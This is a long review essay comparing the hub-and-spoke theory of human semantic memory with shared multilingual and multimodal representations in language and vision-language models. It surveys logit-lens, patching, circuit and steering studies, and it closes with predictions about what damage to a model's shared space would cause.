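MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* quotes the computer scientist Mor Geva Pipek as saying that the hypothesis "holds in modern language models". The models that Wu and colleagues tested came out between 2022 and 2024, and most were small even by the standards of the time. Later studies have repeated some of the tests on newer models, but none of those discussed here repeats them all.

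Bayazit and colleagues come closest to replicating the anchoring result. They gave models 16,146 translation prompts in nine languages, none of them English, and used the logit lens to measure the probability of the right answer in each language. Llama-2 often gave the English word a fairly high probability, much as Wu and colleagues would expect. The effect was weaker in Aya-23, a more multilingual model, and weaker still in Apertus, which shifted to the target language earlier. Anchoring to English seems to lessen as models become more multilingual, which fits Wu and colleagues' results for BLOOM and Baichuan-2. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

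Evidence from models that reason in Japanese also suggests that training matters. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens earlier than two Japanese-oriented models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, when all three answered difficult science questions in English. Swallow and CAT-Thinking behaved similarly until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to tokens from other languages. The comparison is a limited test of Wu and colleagues' claim because it can't distinguish Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters.

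*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) suggests that larger models might do more of their work in separate regions for each language and less in the shared space, because they have more neurons that specialise in particular languages. This could explain why a model sometimes answers the same question differently in two languages. If this is right, results from small models would exaggerate the hub in larger ones. However, Wu and colleagues did not find that the middle layers favoured the dominant language any less when they went from 7 or 8 billion parameters to 70 billion.

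For speech, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares how Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o arrange a set of spoken inputs with how they arrange the same inputs as text. In both models, the two arrangements were most alike in the middle layers, as the hub hypothesis would suggest. But when the researchers adjusted the hidden states for speech at the input layer to match the averages and spread of those for text, accuracy on a set of reasoning problems fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. The same adjustment at the last layer lowered it only to 61.2%. The fall at the input layer could mean that early layers depend on the features that distinguish speech from text, which would be compatible with a shared space later in the model.

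Two studies of images provide weaker support. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks hidden states into features that are often easier to interpret. It reports that many of the same features became active when LLaVA defined a clock in words and when it described a picture of one. But the features for the picture came from LLaVA's written response, so they may overlap only because both texts are about clocks.

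*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) finds that many of the most active neurons are the same in language models and vision-language models. Some overlap is expected, because a vision-language model usually starts out as a language model. A neuron can also be active in both models without representing a picture and its caption in the same way.

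## Is the models' shared space free of modality, or is it built on language?

In the 2007 version of the hub-and-spoke theory, the hub contains no features and favours no spoke. The middle layers of an English-dominant language model seem different. Researchers, including Wu and colleagues, have used the logit lens to find English words in these layers even when the model's input and output are in Chinese. If the layers work in a kind of English, they resemble a spoke more than a hub.

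### Where the English comes from

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, began this debate by testing Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then "fleur", which the model should follow with 花 ("flower"). Other prompts asked the model to repeat a Chinese word or to fill a gap in a Chinese definition. The 139 Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English translations, so the logit lens directly gave a probability for each word in both languages.

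In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word became more probable than the English one only near the final layers. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English equivalent.

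The model might be translating its input into English, working in English and translating the result back. Or it might be working with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to the output vectors of English words than to those of words in other languages. The English might also come from the logit lens itself.

Wendler and colleagues favour the concept space, partly because of a measure they call token energy. To compute it, they average the squared cosines between a hidden state and all the output vectors, divide by the same average for pairs of output vectors, and take the square root. It is typically about 1 for a vector that points towards a word and near 0 for one at right angles to almost every word. In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, it stayed around 20% until layer 70, even while English dominated the lens's output, and then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English.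 Most of the hidden state therefore pointed in directions that barely affect the lens's output.

They illustrate this with a space of three coordinates, one for English versus Chinese, one for a concept such as sweetness and one for everything else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the output vectors are (1, 1, 0) for "sweet" and (−1, 1, 0) for its Chinese equivalent, 甜, and that the hidden state is (1, 4, 10). The dot products are 5 and 3, so if these are the only two words, softmax gives "sweet" a probability of 0.88. But the coordinate for English versus Chinese accounts for less than 1% of the hidden state's squared length. The output probabilities can therefore make a slight lean towards English look like a strong preference.

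But low token energy doesn't rule out translation into English. Hidden states for English text also have to carry context, so they probably point mostly away from the output vectors too. A model could turn Chinese into the same states it uses for English and still have low token energy.

### Testing the explanations

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* argues that models make their main decisions in an English-centred space. The researchers had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens readings. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2 and 41% in Aya-23, the most multilingual of the four. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the". When the researchers used vectors to steer the topic of the models' sentences, vectors from English text generally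 worked better than vectors from text in the output language.

They infer that the space isn't universal, because if it were, steering vectors from all languages should work about equally well. But a model trained mostly on English may represent each topic more clearly in English, which would make English vectors work better even in a shared concept space. Another of their results fits a concept space well. They mixed the hidden states for a question about a capital city in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and accuracy fell only slightly, as one would expect if each state were the sum of a part for the answer, such as Ottawa, and a part for the language.

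Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether concept and language can vary separately. They gave Llama-2 one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Copying it at any layer up to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Copying it at the next few layers produced "lemon" in Italian, and copying it from about layer 17 onward produced "book" in Italian. The model evidently determines the output language before the concept, although Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order.

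Dumas and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for a concept over several languages and patched in the average. Llama-2 translated better with it, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if each language had a separate concept of, say, a book. They report that their observations generalise to six other models.

This is good evidence that languages share concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts are neutral. If the model turned "Buch", "livre" and "libro" into the same English state, their average would also be that state, and it would work well.

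The order in which English and content appear is more informative. *Language Defaults Before Content* describes patching experiments on Gemma-3, a model with 34 layers. The researchers found passages that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied a hidden state from the good run into the bad one. When the good run's target was English, copying the state at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. Whether the state came from the same passage or a different one made no measurable difference.

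Information about the particular passage did not transfer until layer 17. In a four-choice reading test, copying the state from a version of the question the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from other questions left accuracy at about chance. The choice of a specific language other than English did not transfer until around layer 24.

If the English in the middle layers were the word for a concept, it shouldn't appear before the concept does. In Gemma-3, it looks more like a default output language that later layers override. But the researchers changed only the last token of the prompt, so the model could still have represented the passage in something like English at earlier tokens.

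Another test is to train a model without any English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and others on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They used a separate network to break each model's processing into features, then measured how evenly each feature responded to the different languages. If *p*ₗ is the share of a feature's activity that comes from language *l*, the feature's score is −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ, rescaled to run from 0 for a feature that responds to one language to 1 for one that responds equally to all.

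In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers whatever the share of English, even in the model without English. A feature for commas or numerals would also score highly, so the score doesn't measure only shared meaning. However, when Harrasse and colleagues traced how the models completed sentences about seasons or weekdays, they again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. They conclude that a shared space needs neither English nor any other dominant language, although English-dominant models may still lean towards English.

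In larger models, too, whether languages share a space is separate from whether that space favours one language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that the logit lens decoded mostly English from the middle-to-upper layers of Llama-2 and a mixture of languages from those of BLOOM. Within each model, the proportions of languages were much the same whatever language the question was in.

The logit lens probably exaggerates the lean toward English. Bayazit and colleagues found less English in the same hidden states when they used other methods, including the tuned lens. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because they expected it to remove the signal they were looking for. Bayazit and colleagues also note that a hidden state can lie in one language's region and still decode as a word from another, in which case both readings are correct. Steering and patching experiments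 don't use the lens and also show a special role for English, so the lens can't be the whole explanation.

Models therefore most likely use concepts common to several languages, but lean towards English when English dominates their training. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) summarises earlier work in similar terms. The size of the lean remains unclear because each method gives a different estimate.

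### Languages are not modalities

A space that French and Chinese share may still be specific to language. A bilingual person hears and speaks both languages with the same ears and mouth, so they count as much the same modality in the hub-and-spoke theory. Experiments with translations can show that a model's concepts don't depend on English, but not that they don't depend on language. Testing that requires non-verbal input, such as images or sounds.

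A space built entirely from text can at least accommodate images. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) describes an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues joined a trained vision model to a trained language model without changing either. They trained only a linear projection, a matrix that turns the vision model's vectors into input for the language model. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them, so the language model's layers must already have had a structure that worked for visual information.

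If so, further training on images might change a model's concepts very little. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven pairs of models, each made up of a language model and a vision-language model built from it. The tests used only text and covered taxonomic knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal.

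In one test, Qin and colleagues gave a model a description of a scene containing, for example, a dog, and asked whether the scene included any mammals. To get credit, the model also had to reject four wrong categories, such as fruits. The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs. But when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is a feline, the two models in most pairs did about equally well.

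Qin and colleagues also compared how each model's output vectors arranged a large set of nouns. Within each pair, the correlation between the two arrangements was at least 0.95. Both models matched a standard hierarchy of English nouns about equally well, with correlations of roughly 0.4. They conclude that visual training hardly changes taxonomic knowledge but helps a model use it in a task. This resembles the theory's distinction between the hub and semantic control, although the study does not show that the models have a separate control system.

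The evidence is weaker for the middle layers, where the shared space lies, because the model uses output vectors only at the end, to produce words. Qin and colleagues examined hidden states in only one pair, Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version, and found differences. For instance, the similarity between the hidden states for "dog" and "mammal" was a better predictor of correct answers in the vision-language model than in the text-only one. Models can also learn taxonomy well from text, so training on images might change their knowledge of colour, shape or layout much more.

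The study gives weak evidence that images contributed something. The vision-language version of Qwen2.5 did better on categories whose members look alike, with an estimated effect of 0.52. The estimate for the text-only version was 0.23 and wasn't statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates, 0.29, has a standard error of about 0.25 if they are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

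In the models that Qin and colleagues tested, the arrangement of concepts seems to come mainly from text. Rogers and colleagues' 2004 network, by contrast, learned from vision and language together, and both shaped its hub.

### Do all models converge on language?

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* makes the broader claim that separately trained models converge towards language. The researchers compared 58 models: 29 for language, 22 for images and seven for point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in three dimensions. Except for a few controls, each model had learned from only one modality.

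Most similarity measures give the same result whichever model comes first, so they can't reveal a direction. The researchers therefore used a measure called cycle-kNN on 1,024 images, each with a matching text. For an image of a duck, they found the ten texts closest to the duck's text in a language model's space. They then took the image matching each of those texts and found the ten images closest to it in a vision model's space. The cycle succeeded if the duck's image was among the images found, and the score was the proportion of items that succeeded. Starting with the images instead gave a second score.

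| Models A and B | Starting in A's space | Starting in B's space | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images and language | 0.566 | 0.577 | 0.010 |
| Point clouds and language | 0.598 | 0.628 | 0.030 |
| Point clouds and images | 0.674 | 0.720 | 0.046 |

The gap between images and language is tiny, but it favoured language in 530 of the 638 pairs of models. The researchers take this to mean that vision approaches language more than the reverse.

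The measurements don't establish that other models are moving towards language models. The scores compare finished models, so they don't track change over time. The gap also did not depend on the models' size. The researchers' simulations show that a gap can arise simply because one space packs its items more tightly than the other, and language spaces were among the most compact. The largest gap in the table doesn't involve language. The results suggest only that language models have compact neighbourhoods.

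He and colleagues measured direction in another way, using linear regression to predict a vision model's vectors from a language model's, and the reverse. Agreement was low in the earliest layers and highest in the middle to late ones. It depended on meaning, since turning images grey did not noticeably reduce it but removing the main objects did. Scrambling the words of captions made them harder to predict from images.

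Prediction was asymmetric here too. Even early layers of the language models could predict late layers of the vision models, while early vision layers predicted no language layer well. He and colleagues infer that language models move beyond surface form at earlier layers than vision models do. Another reason may be that the person who wrote the caption had already decided what matters in the picture, so the language model has less of that selection left to do.

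A hub is a part of one system through which the spokes communicate, so agreement between separate models isn't a hub, whatever its direction. No signal passes between these models, and researchers have to fit a regression to map one model's representations onto the other's. Similarly, one person's visual cortex might arrange animals much as another person's language regions do, but that wouldn't tell us whether either brain has a hub. Even within one brain, a defender of the distributed-only view could accept that vision and language arrange things alike, since both reflect the same world. Agreement would make a hub easier to build, though, which may be why a linear projection was enough for Merullo and colleagues.

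### Which human hub does it resemble?

Models can be compared with the graded version of the human theory as well as with the uniform hub of 2007. In the graded version, parts of the ATLs respond more strongly to particular modalities, and the left ATL responds more strongly to words. A bias towards language therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a hub.

The human hub seems to hold both verbal and non-verbal knowledge, since people who lose anterior temporal lobe tissue lose both. A close counterpart in a model would have to hold both too, but current evidence for that is patchy. For instance, Zeng and colleagues' steering vectors for left and right hardly transferred between text and images, so some of what images contain may lie outside the shared directions.

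A language-anchored space is thus most like an extreme graded hub, with nearly every unit close to the language spoke. It can represent images and sounds, so it is transmodal in a loose sense, but language supplies most of its structure. It also resembles a proposal from supporters of the distributed-only view, that people generalise through language and need no general hub. That proposal fits poorly with the old experiment on a monkey's temporal lobes, but it describes fairly well a vision-language model built on an already trained language model.

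The resemblance may depend on how engineers build models. BLOOM and the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English show that a shared space needn't be anchored to one dominant language. It is less certain whether a multimodal space can avoid being anchored to language altogether, because many vision-language models start as language models. Chameleon, which Meta trained on text and images together from the beginning, passed Wu and colleagues' test with photographs and captions, but its representations of photographs showed little anchoring to individual words. A hub less dependent on language might look like this, though Chameleon is only one model.

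## Does a transformer contain anything like spokes and a hub?

In the hub-and-spoke theory, things with similar meanings have similar representations, and information enters through one spoke, passes through the hub and leaves through other spokes. A language model could arrange concepts much as a brain does but move information quite differently. The language models discussed so far are transformers, which process every token through the same stack of layers.

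### Following a picture of a dog

*Model of human cognition* (Wu, 2025) describes how visual cortex processes a picture in stages. Cells in the first area respond to edges, those in the next areas to contours and simple shapes, and those in the inferior temporal cortex to whole objects or categories. According to the hub-and-spoke theory, activity from a picture of a dog then reaches the ATLs, which produce a pattern similar to those for wolves and cats. Activity spreads from there to the other spokes, so the person can say "dog", imagine a bark or reach out to stroke the animal. Varma adds that the hub also retrieves whether dogs are pleasant or frightening.

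Now suppose a vision-language model receives the same picture with the question "What sound does this animal make?" A separate network, the image encoder, divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. An adapter, which can be as simple as one matrix, converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses. The model puts them in front of the vectors for the question, and they all pass through the same layers. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next word, perhaps "woof".

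| | Hub-and-spoke theory | Typical vision-language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry for pictures | Visual cortex | Image encoder and adapter |
| Entry for words | Hearing or sight, then the speech spoke | A stored vector for each token |
| Hub | One region on both sides of the brain, with one pattern at a time | A range of middle layers, with a hidden state for every token |
| Route between modalities | Through the hub | Attention, in any layer |
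| Direction | Both ways, until the pattern settles | Upwards only |
| Output | Speech, drawing, action | The next text token |
| Learning | Filling in every modality from any other | Predicting text |
| Control | A separate system | The same layers |

### A place and a stage

The image encoder is the part of the model most like a spoke, since it handles only one kind of information and engineers usually train it separately. Language has no comparable part, because each token starts as a stored vector and any further processing happens in layers that images also pass through. If the early layers are the language spoke, then images pass through that spoke on their way to the hub, an arrangement with no parallel in the theory.

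The hub is harder to match to part of a transformer. In the brain it is a region that a signal could in principle bypass, but its counterpart in a transformer is the middle layers, which every token passes through. The fact that both images and words pass through them is therefore not evidence of a hub. Simulations of the human theory suggest that a network uses what several modalities have in common only if all of those modalities share some units and weights. A transformer meets that condition in every layer, not just the middle ones. But its hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so images and text can share weights while using largely different directions.

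A model also has no single pattern for the dog. A picture of 256 patches and a ten-token question produce 266 hidden states in each layer, and dozens of them may represent the dog. In the 2004 network, one set of 64 hub units settled on one pattern for the whole animal.

Another difference is that attention lets a word take in information from image patches in any layer, so nothing forces visual information into a common code before language can use it. Jackson and colleagues found that a network's hub learned less of what the modalities shared when signals could take a shorter path around it. A transformer has such paths throughout, but researchers have to look inside trained models to find out whether it relies on them.

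### Where pictures meet words

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model to find the layer where representations of images start to resemble those of language. They joined CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between them. The language model's weights never changed, so its layers had learned from text alone.

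They then used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the hidden states of the text-only Gemma model. If an image vector resembles the vectors the model uses for language, an autoencoder should be able to rebuild it accurately from a few language features. It couldn't in the early layers, but both the error and the number of active features fell with depth. The researchers also took the three strongest features for each of 1,000 images and asked GPT-4o whether a description of any of them matched something in the picture. All three measures levelled off around layer 18.

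This result is consistent with a shared space that images reach late, about 70% of the way through the model. It also shows that layers trained only on text move image vectors towards language features. But the experiment couldn't have revealed a neutral hub, because only language features were available. The design probably also makes images reach the shared space later, since neither the image encoder nor the language model could adapt to the other.

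Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* for something closer to parallel routes that join near the end. They mainly studied PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model that turns a picture into 1,024 vectors. These image vectors changed little between layers in the first ten layers and somewhat more after that, while the text vectors changed sharply at layer 7. The researchers also copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the model's output changed using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average was 0.20 when they replaced the image states and 34.23 when they replaced the text states. They conclude that the model works on the text first and retrieves the image only in the last layers.

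The two numbers aren't really comparable. The text states include that of the last token, from which the model produces its answer, so replacing it with an early version is almost certain to ruin the output. The model never produces an answer directly from the image states, so replacing them in late layers would do little harm if the text states already contained the necessary image information. Copying early image states into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which suggests that some image information passes into the text states there.

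Shanbhag and colleagues also report that the last token paid much less attention to the average image token than to the average text token in every layer, although attention to the image rose somewhat toward the final layers. The image as a whole could still have received most of the attention, because there are 1,024 image tokens and a token's attention weights add up to 1. An average weight of only 0.0009 on each image token would account for 92% of the total. Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used 100 to 200 samples and fairly small models.

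Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors entering a language model already resemble text vectors from its later layers, presumably because the image encoder has done much of the processing. If so, tests that compare images and text at the same layer could miss an earlier match between them, which complicates most of the work above.

### Shared layers, separate parts

Two inputs can have similar hidden states even if different components of the model process them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied these components in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave three models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version. In the counting task, for example, the model had to say how many bananas were in a picture or in a list such as "car flower banana". The other tasks were doing arithmetic, identifying the order of objects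 in a scene, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

For each version, the researchers estimated how much every attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) and every MLP neuron contributed to the right answer. They then found the smallest group of top-scoring components that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Interpretability researchers call such a group a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared components by the total number of distinct components across the two, then rescaled the result so that 0 meant the overlap expected by chance and 1 meant identical circuits.

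They also swapped parts of the circuits. For instance, they ran the text task with the components that had handled the question in the picture task, then checked whether the model still preferred the right answer.

| Tokens | Overlap between picture and text circuits | Effect of exchanging the components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The picture or the list | Almost none | As bad as using random components |
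| The question | 12% | Little |
| The last token, where the answer forms | 38% | Little |

The components that handle the picture and those that handle the list do different jobs, as one would expect of spokes. The components that handle the question overlap little between the two versions, which is more surprising because the question's words were the same in both. The hub-and-spoke theory says that the same hub units take part whether a person sees an elephant or hears its name, so this low overlap counts against a literal hub. But either set of question components could do the other's job, which would be hard to explain if pictures and text reached them in incompatible forms. The model seems to have parallel parts that work on similar information.

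The overlap scores probably understate how much the circuits share. The picture circuits contained 15% of the model's components on average and the text circuits 7%, and circuits of different sizes can't overlap completely. When several components can do the same job, small differences may also determine which ones are included in a circuit.

A study of factual recall found more sharing, at least in some models. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 vision-language models questions such as which country a glacier is in. The model either saw a photograph of the glacier or read its name. If the model was built on a text-only one, the text-only original answered the written version. The researchers counted only pictures the model could identify, so a wrong answer to a picture question meant it had recognised the thing but failed to recall the fact. Eleven of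 the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six models, with and without instructions to reason in writing first.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
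| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

To find out why, Venhoff and colleagues measured which layers contributed to correct answers in five of the models. With a written name, recall depended on early layers at the name and on middle-to-late layers at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used both sets of layers for pictures, while three LLaVA models used only the later set. Simple classifiers could barely identify a picture's subject from the early hidden states of the LLaVA models, but could do so from the start in Gemma and Qwen. The LLaVA models evidently recognise the glacier too late to use the early layers that would have supplied the facts about it.

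Both studies tested Gemma-3-12B. Nikankin and colleagues compared individual heads and neurons and found little overlap, while *Too Late to Recall* compared whole attention and MLP blocks and found a common route. These results are compatible because pictures and names could use the same layers but different heads and neurons within them.

Training seems to determine whether pictures can use the early route. Qwen2.5-VL, like LLaVA, adds vision to an existing language model, but it then had multimodal training on over four trillion tokens. Newer models still answer less accurately from pictures than from names. According to *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 6% and 11% of the questions in two sets when it was shown a photograph of the thing, compared with 8% and 14% when the question named it. Failed recognition must explain part of this gap, since the model could name what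 was in the photograph for fewer than half of the questions.

### Traffic in one direction

In the human theory, the hub and spokes connect in both directions, so the hub's pattern can change as the spokes respond to it. Evidence that the human ATL works this way is still limited. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* reports agreement between simulations and brain recordings, but only for the right hemisphere, one type of picture and a very simple task.

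Information in a transformer moves up through the layers once for each token it generates. If the model identifies what a picture shows at layer 20, layer 5 can't use the result. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes the same problem in text-only models. Questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where a glacier lies, can fail because the model finds the first fact after the layers that hold the second. The researchers tested this with back-patching, in which they saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the model again and inserted the saved state at an earlier layer. The model could often answer correctly on the second run.

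When Nikankin and colleagues back-patched image states, accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. Back-patching the text versions gave smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases, so the extra computation doesn't fully explain the improvement. The model can evidently use feedback from later layers to earlier ones, which its design doesn't provide. However, they picked the best layers for each case, which may make the gains look a little large.

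Feedback is only part of the problem, though. Back-patching hardly helped with facts in that study, and in *Too Late to Recall* it recovered only 13% of the answers that LLaVA models got wrong when shown pictures but their text-only originals got right. Inserting the text-only model's early MLP outputs for the written name recovered 35%, although inserting them at a random position recovered 16%.

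A transformer does have one slow loop, in which each word it writes becomes part of its input and is processed from the first layer. A model that writes the glacier's name before answering can therefore use the early layers for recall. This probably explains why written reasoning helped most models more with pictures than with names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 28% to 43% with pictures and from 30% to 35% with names. But this loop requires words, whereas the human hub can reactivate a spoke without them.

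Language can also change how a model represents an image, but only if the text comes first, because a token can't take in information from later tokens. Shanbhag and colleagues put the image first, measured no attention from image tokens to text in Qwen2-VL, and interpreted this as a bias towards text. More likely, the order made such attention impossible.

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a question such as "How many shapes are red in the image?", followed by an image of a few coloured shapes. In Qwen, a simple classifier could predict from a shape's hidden states whether the question was about that shape. Its accuracy rose from about chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle-to-late layers. Accuracy stayed at chance when they replaced the question with a description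 or left out the text.

The researchers then compared a shape's hidden states when it was relevant to the question with its states when it wasn't, and subtracted the second from the first. Adding the average difference to an irrelevant shape's states could make the model count that shape. This kind of intervention changed the answer as intended in 60% of counting trials and nearly all trials in two other tasks, more often than random vectors did. The same vectors worked on photographs. In later layers, asking about shape strengthened the part of a hidden state that codes shape more than the part that codes colour, and asking about colour did the reverse. When Song and colleagues stopped the relevant shape's states from changing further, the model became less confident in the right answer.

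This is the closest a transformer in these studies comes to feedback from language to vision. It counts against the idea that images remain a separate, static store until the last layers, and it fits a shared workspace better. But the influence occurs only within the language model's layers, after the image encoder has finished its work, whereas feedback in the brain reaches visual cortex itself.

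### Learning to predict text

The 2004 network had to produce an object's appearance from its name and its name from its appearance, so its hub patterns had to support both tasks.

A model like LLaVA has no image tokens in its vocabulary, so it is trained only to predict text. It has to produce the word "dog" from a picture of a dog, but never a picture from the word. It can therefore discard anything in an image that doesn't help it predict words. This may be one reason why the shared space of such models leans towards language.

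Some models, including Chameleon and the three that Zeng and colleagues steered across modalities, also learn to generate images. Even in those three, the directions for left and right hardly transferred between text and images, so producing both modalities doesn't guarantee a fully shared code. Training on images and text together from the start does seem to help with facts. The five models in *Too Late to Recall* that were trained this way lost at most four percentage points when a picture replaced a name, while the four LLaVA models lost between 11 and 18. This fits the human theory's claim that a hub develops through experience that combines the modalities. Varma points out that a language model's weights stay fixed after training, while people continue to learn.

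### What counts as a spoke

Wu and colleagues treat each language, along with code, arithmetic, images and sounds, as a data type with its own route into the hub. In the human theory, English and Chinese would share the speech spoke, and a programmer uses the same visual cortex to read Python and a novel. Translations should still have similar hub patterns under the human theory, since different words can lead to the same concept.

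If different languages and programming code aren't counted as separate modalities, most of the models in this section have only two, text and images. As with the 2004 network, that is too few to distinguish a general hub from a link between one pair. A better test would use a model that handles text, images and sound, and check whether sounds and images share a representation that isn't simply the one used for text.

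### Control without a controller

In the human theory, semantic control is a separate system. *The spatiotemporal dynamics of semantic integration in the human brain* cites evidence that one frontal area becomes more active when people have to choose between meanings. Another frontal area and the posterior middle temporal gyrus become more active when they have to retrieve a weak association. In Hoffman and colleagues' network, the control process keeps the possible answers active while signals circulate and the network settles on the one that best fits the word in question.

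A transformer has no separate part for semantic control. The question passes through the same layers as the picture, and attention determines what the last token takes from each. Nikankin and colleagues found that components that handle the question can work for both pictures and text. This resembles human semantic control, which also works across modalities, but these components sit in the same layers as those that handle the picture.

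More importantly, Song and colleagues found that the question changes an object's hidden states in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-VL, where the hub is supposed to be. The human hub, by contrast, is supposed to give a dog the same pattern whatever the task, and Jackson and colleagues' networks formed better concepts when control acted on the spokes and not directly on the hub. However, the vector that marks an object as relevant in Qwen2.5-VL mostly worked across tasks and objects, so it seems to be largely independent of what the object is. A model might therefore keep a stable code for "dog" in some directions and use others for the task, which would separate knowledge from control within the same hidden states.

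## What would damage to a model's hub have to do?

Patients with semantic dementia lose knowledge they used to have. The evidence for a hub in models, by contrast, is mostly that hidden states for similar meanings lie close together and that vectors from one data type can steer the output for another. Neither result shows what a model would lose without its shared space.

### Steering and removal

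Adding a vector shows only that later layers respond to it, but Wu and colleagues conclude from their interventions that models actively use the shared space while processing input. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of how vision-language models represent images, similarly treats a direction's effect on the output as proof that the model uses it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes steering, which suggests that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour in some context, from ablation, which sets the feature to zero and suggests that it is necessary. A hub has to be necessary, because every modality is supposed to depend on it.

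In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) found that strongly steering a feature can change a model's behaviour far more than varying the feature within its normal range. They studied a feature of Gemma 2 that other researchers had linked to declining questions about unfamiliar people, places, films and songs. Strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high value within its normal range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Che and Li also swapped the feature's values between matched questions about familiar and unfamiliar things. Putting the "unfamiliar" value into a question about something familiar reproduced 12% of the usual difference in behaviour, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither effect was reliably different from zero.

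A small effect from removing something in one place is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 that reproduced 89% of the difference when they inserted it, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Other components may carry the same information and make up for the loss. A separate test removed a direction linked to refusing instructions. Refusals fell by 5 points when it was removed at one layer and token, and by 45 points when it was removed at all layers and tokens.

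It is also hard to tell where in the network a steering vector takes effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases with a clear steering effect, the effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 18 to 25. The vector had apparently passed through the middle layers without being converted into anything else. The same might be true of Wu and colleagues' sentiment vectors, which were added at layer 17 of 32.

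### Predictions from patients

| Finding in people | Prediction for a model |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic dementia impairs knowledge tested with words, pictures and sounds | Damage to the hub lowers accuracy in text, image and sound tasks together |
| Patients tend to fail the same items in different tasks | An item lost in text is also lost in images and sounds |
| Familiar and typical things survive longest | Things that are common in the training data or typical of their category survive longest |
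| Patients can still say "animal" when they no longer say "zebra" | Specific knowledge goes before general knowledge |
| Simple knowledge of numbers survives | Equally hard tasks that don't depend on meaning survive |
| Magnetic stimulation of a parietal area slows the naming only of things people handle | Damage to a spoke impairs one modality or one category |

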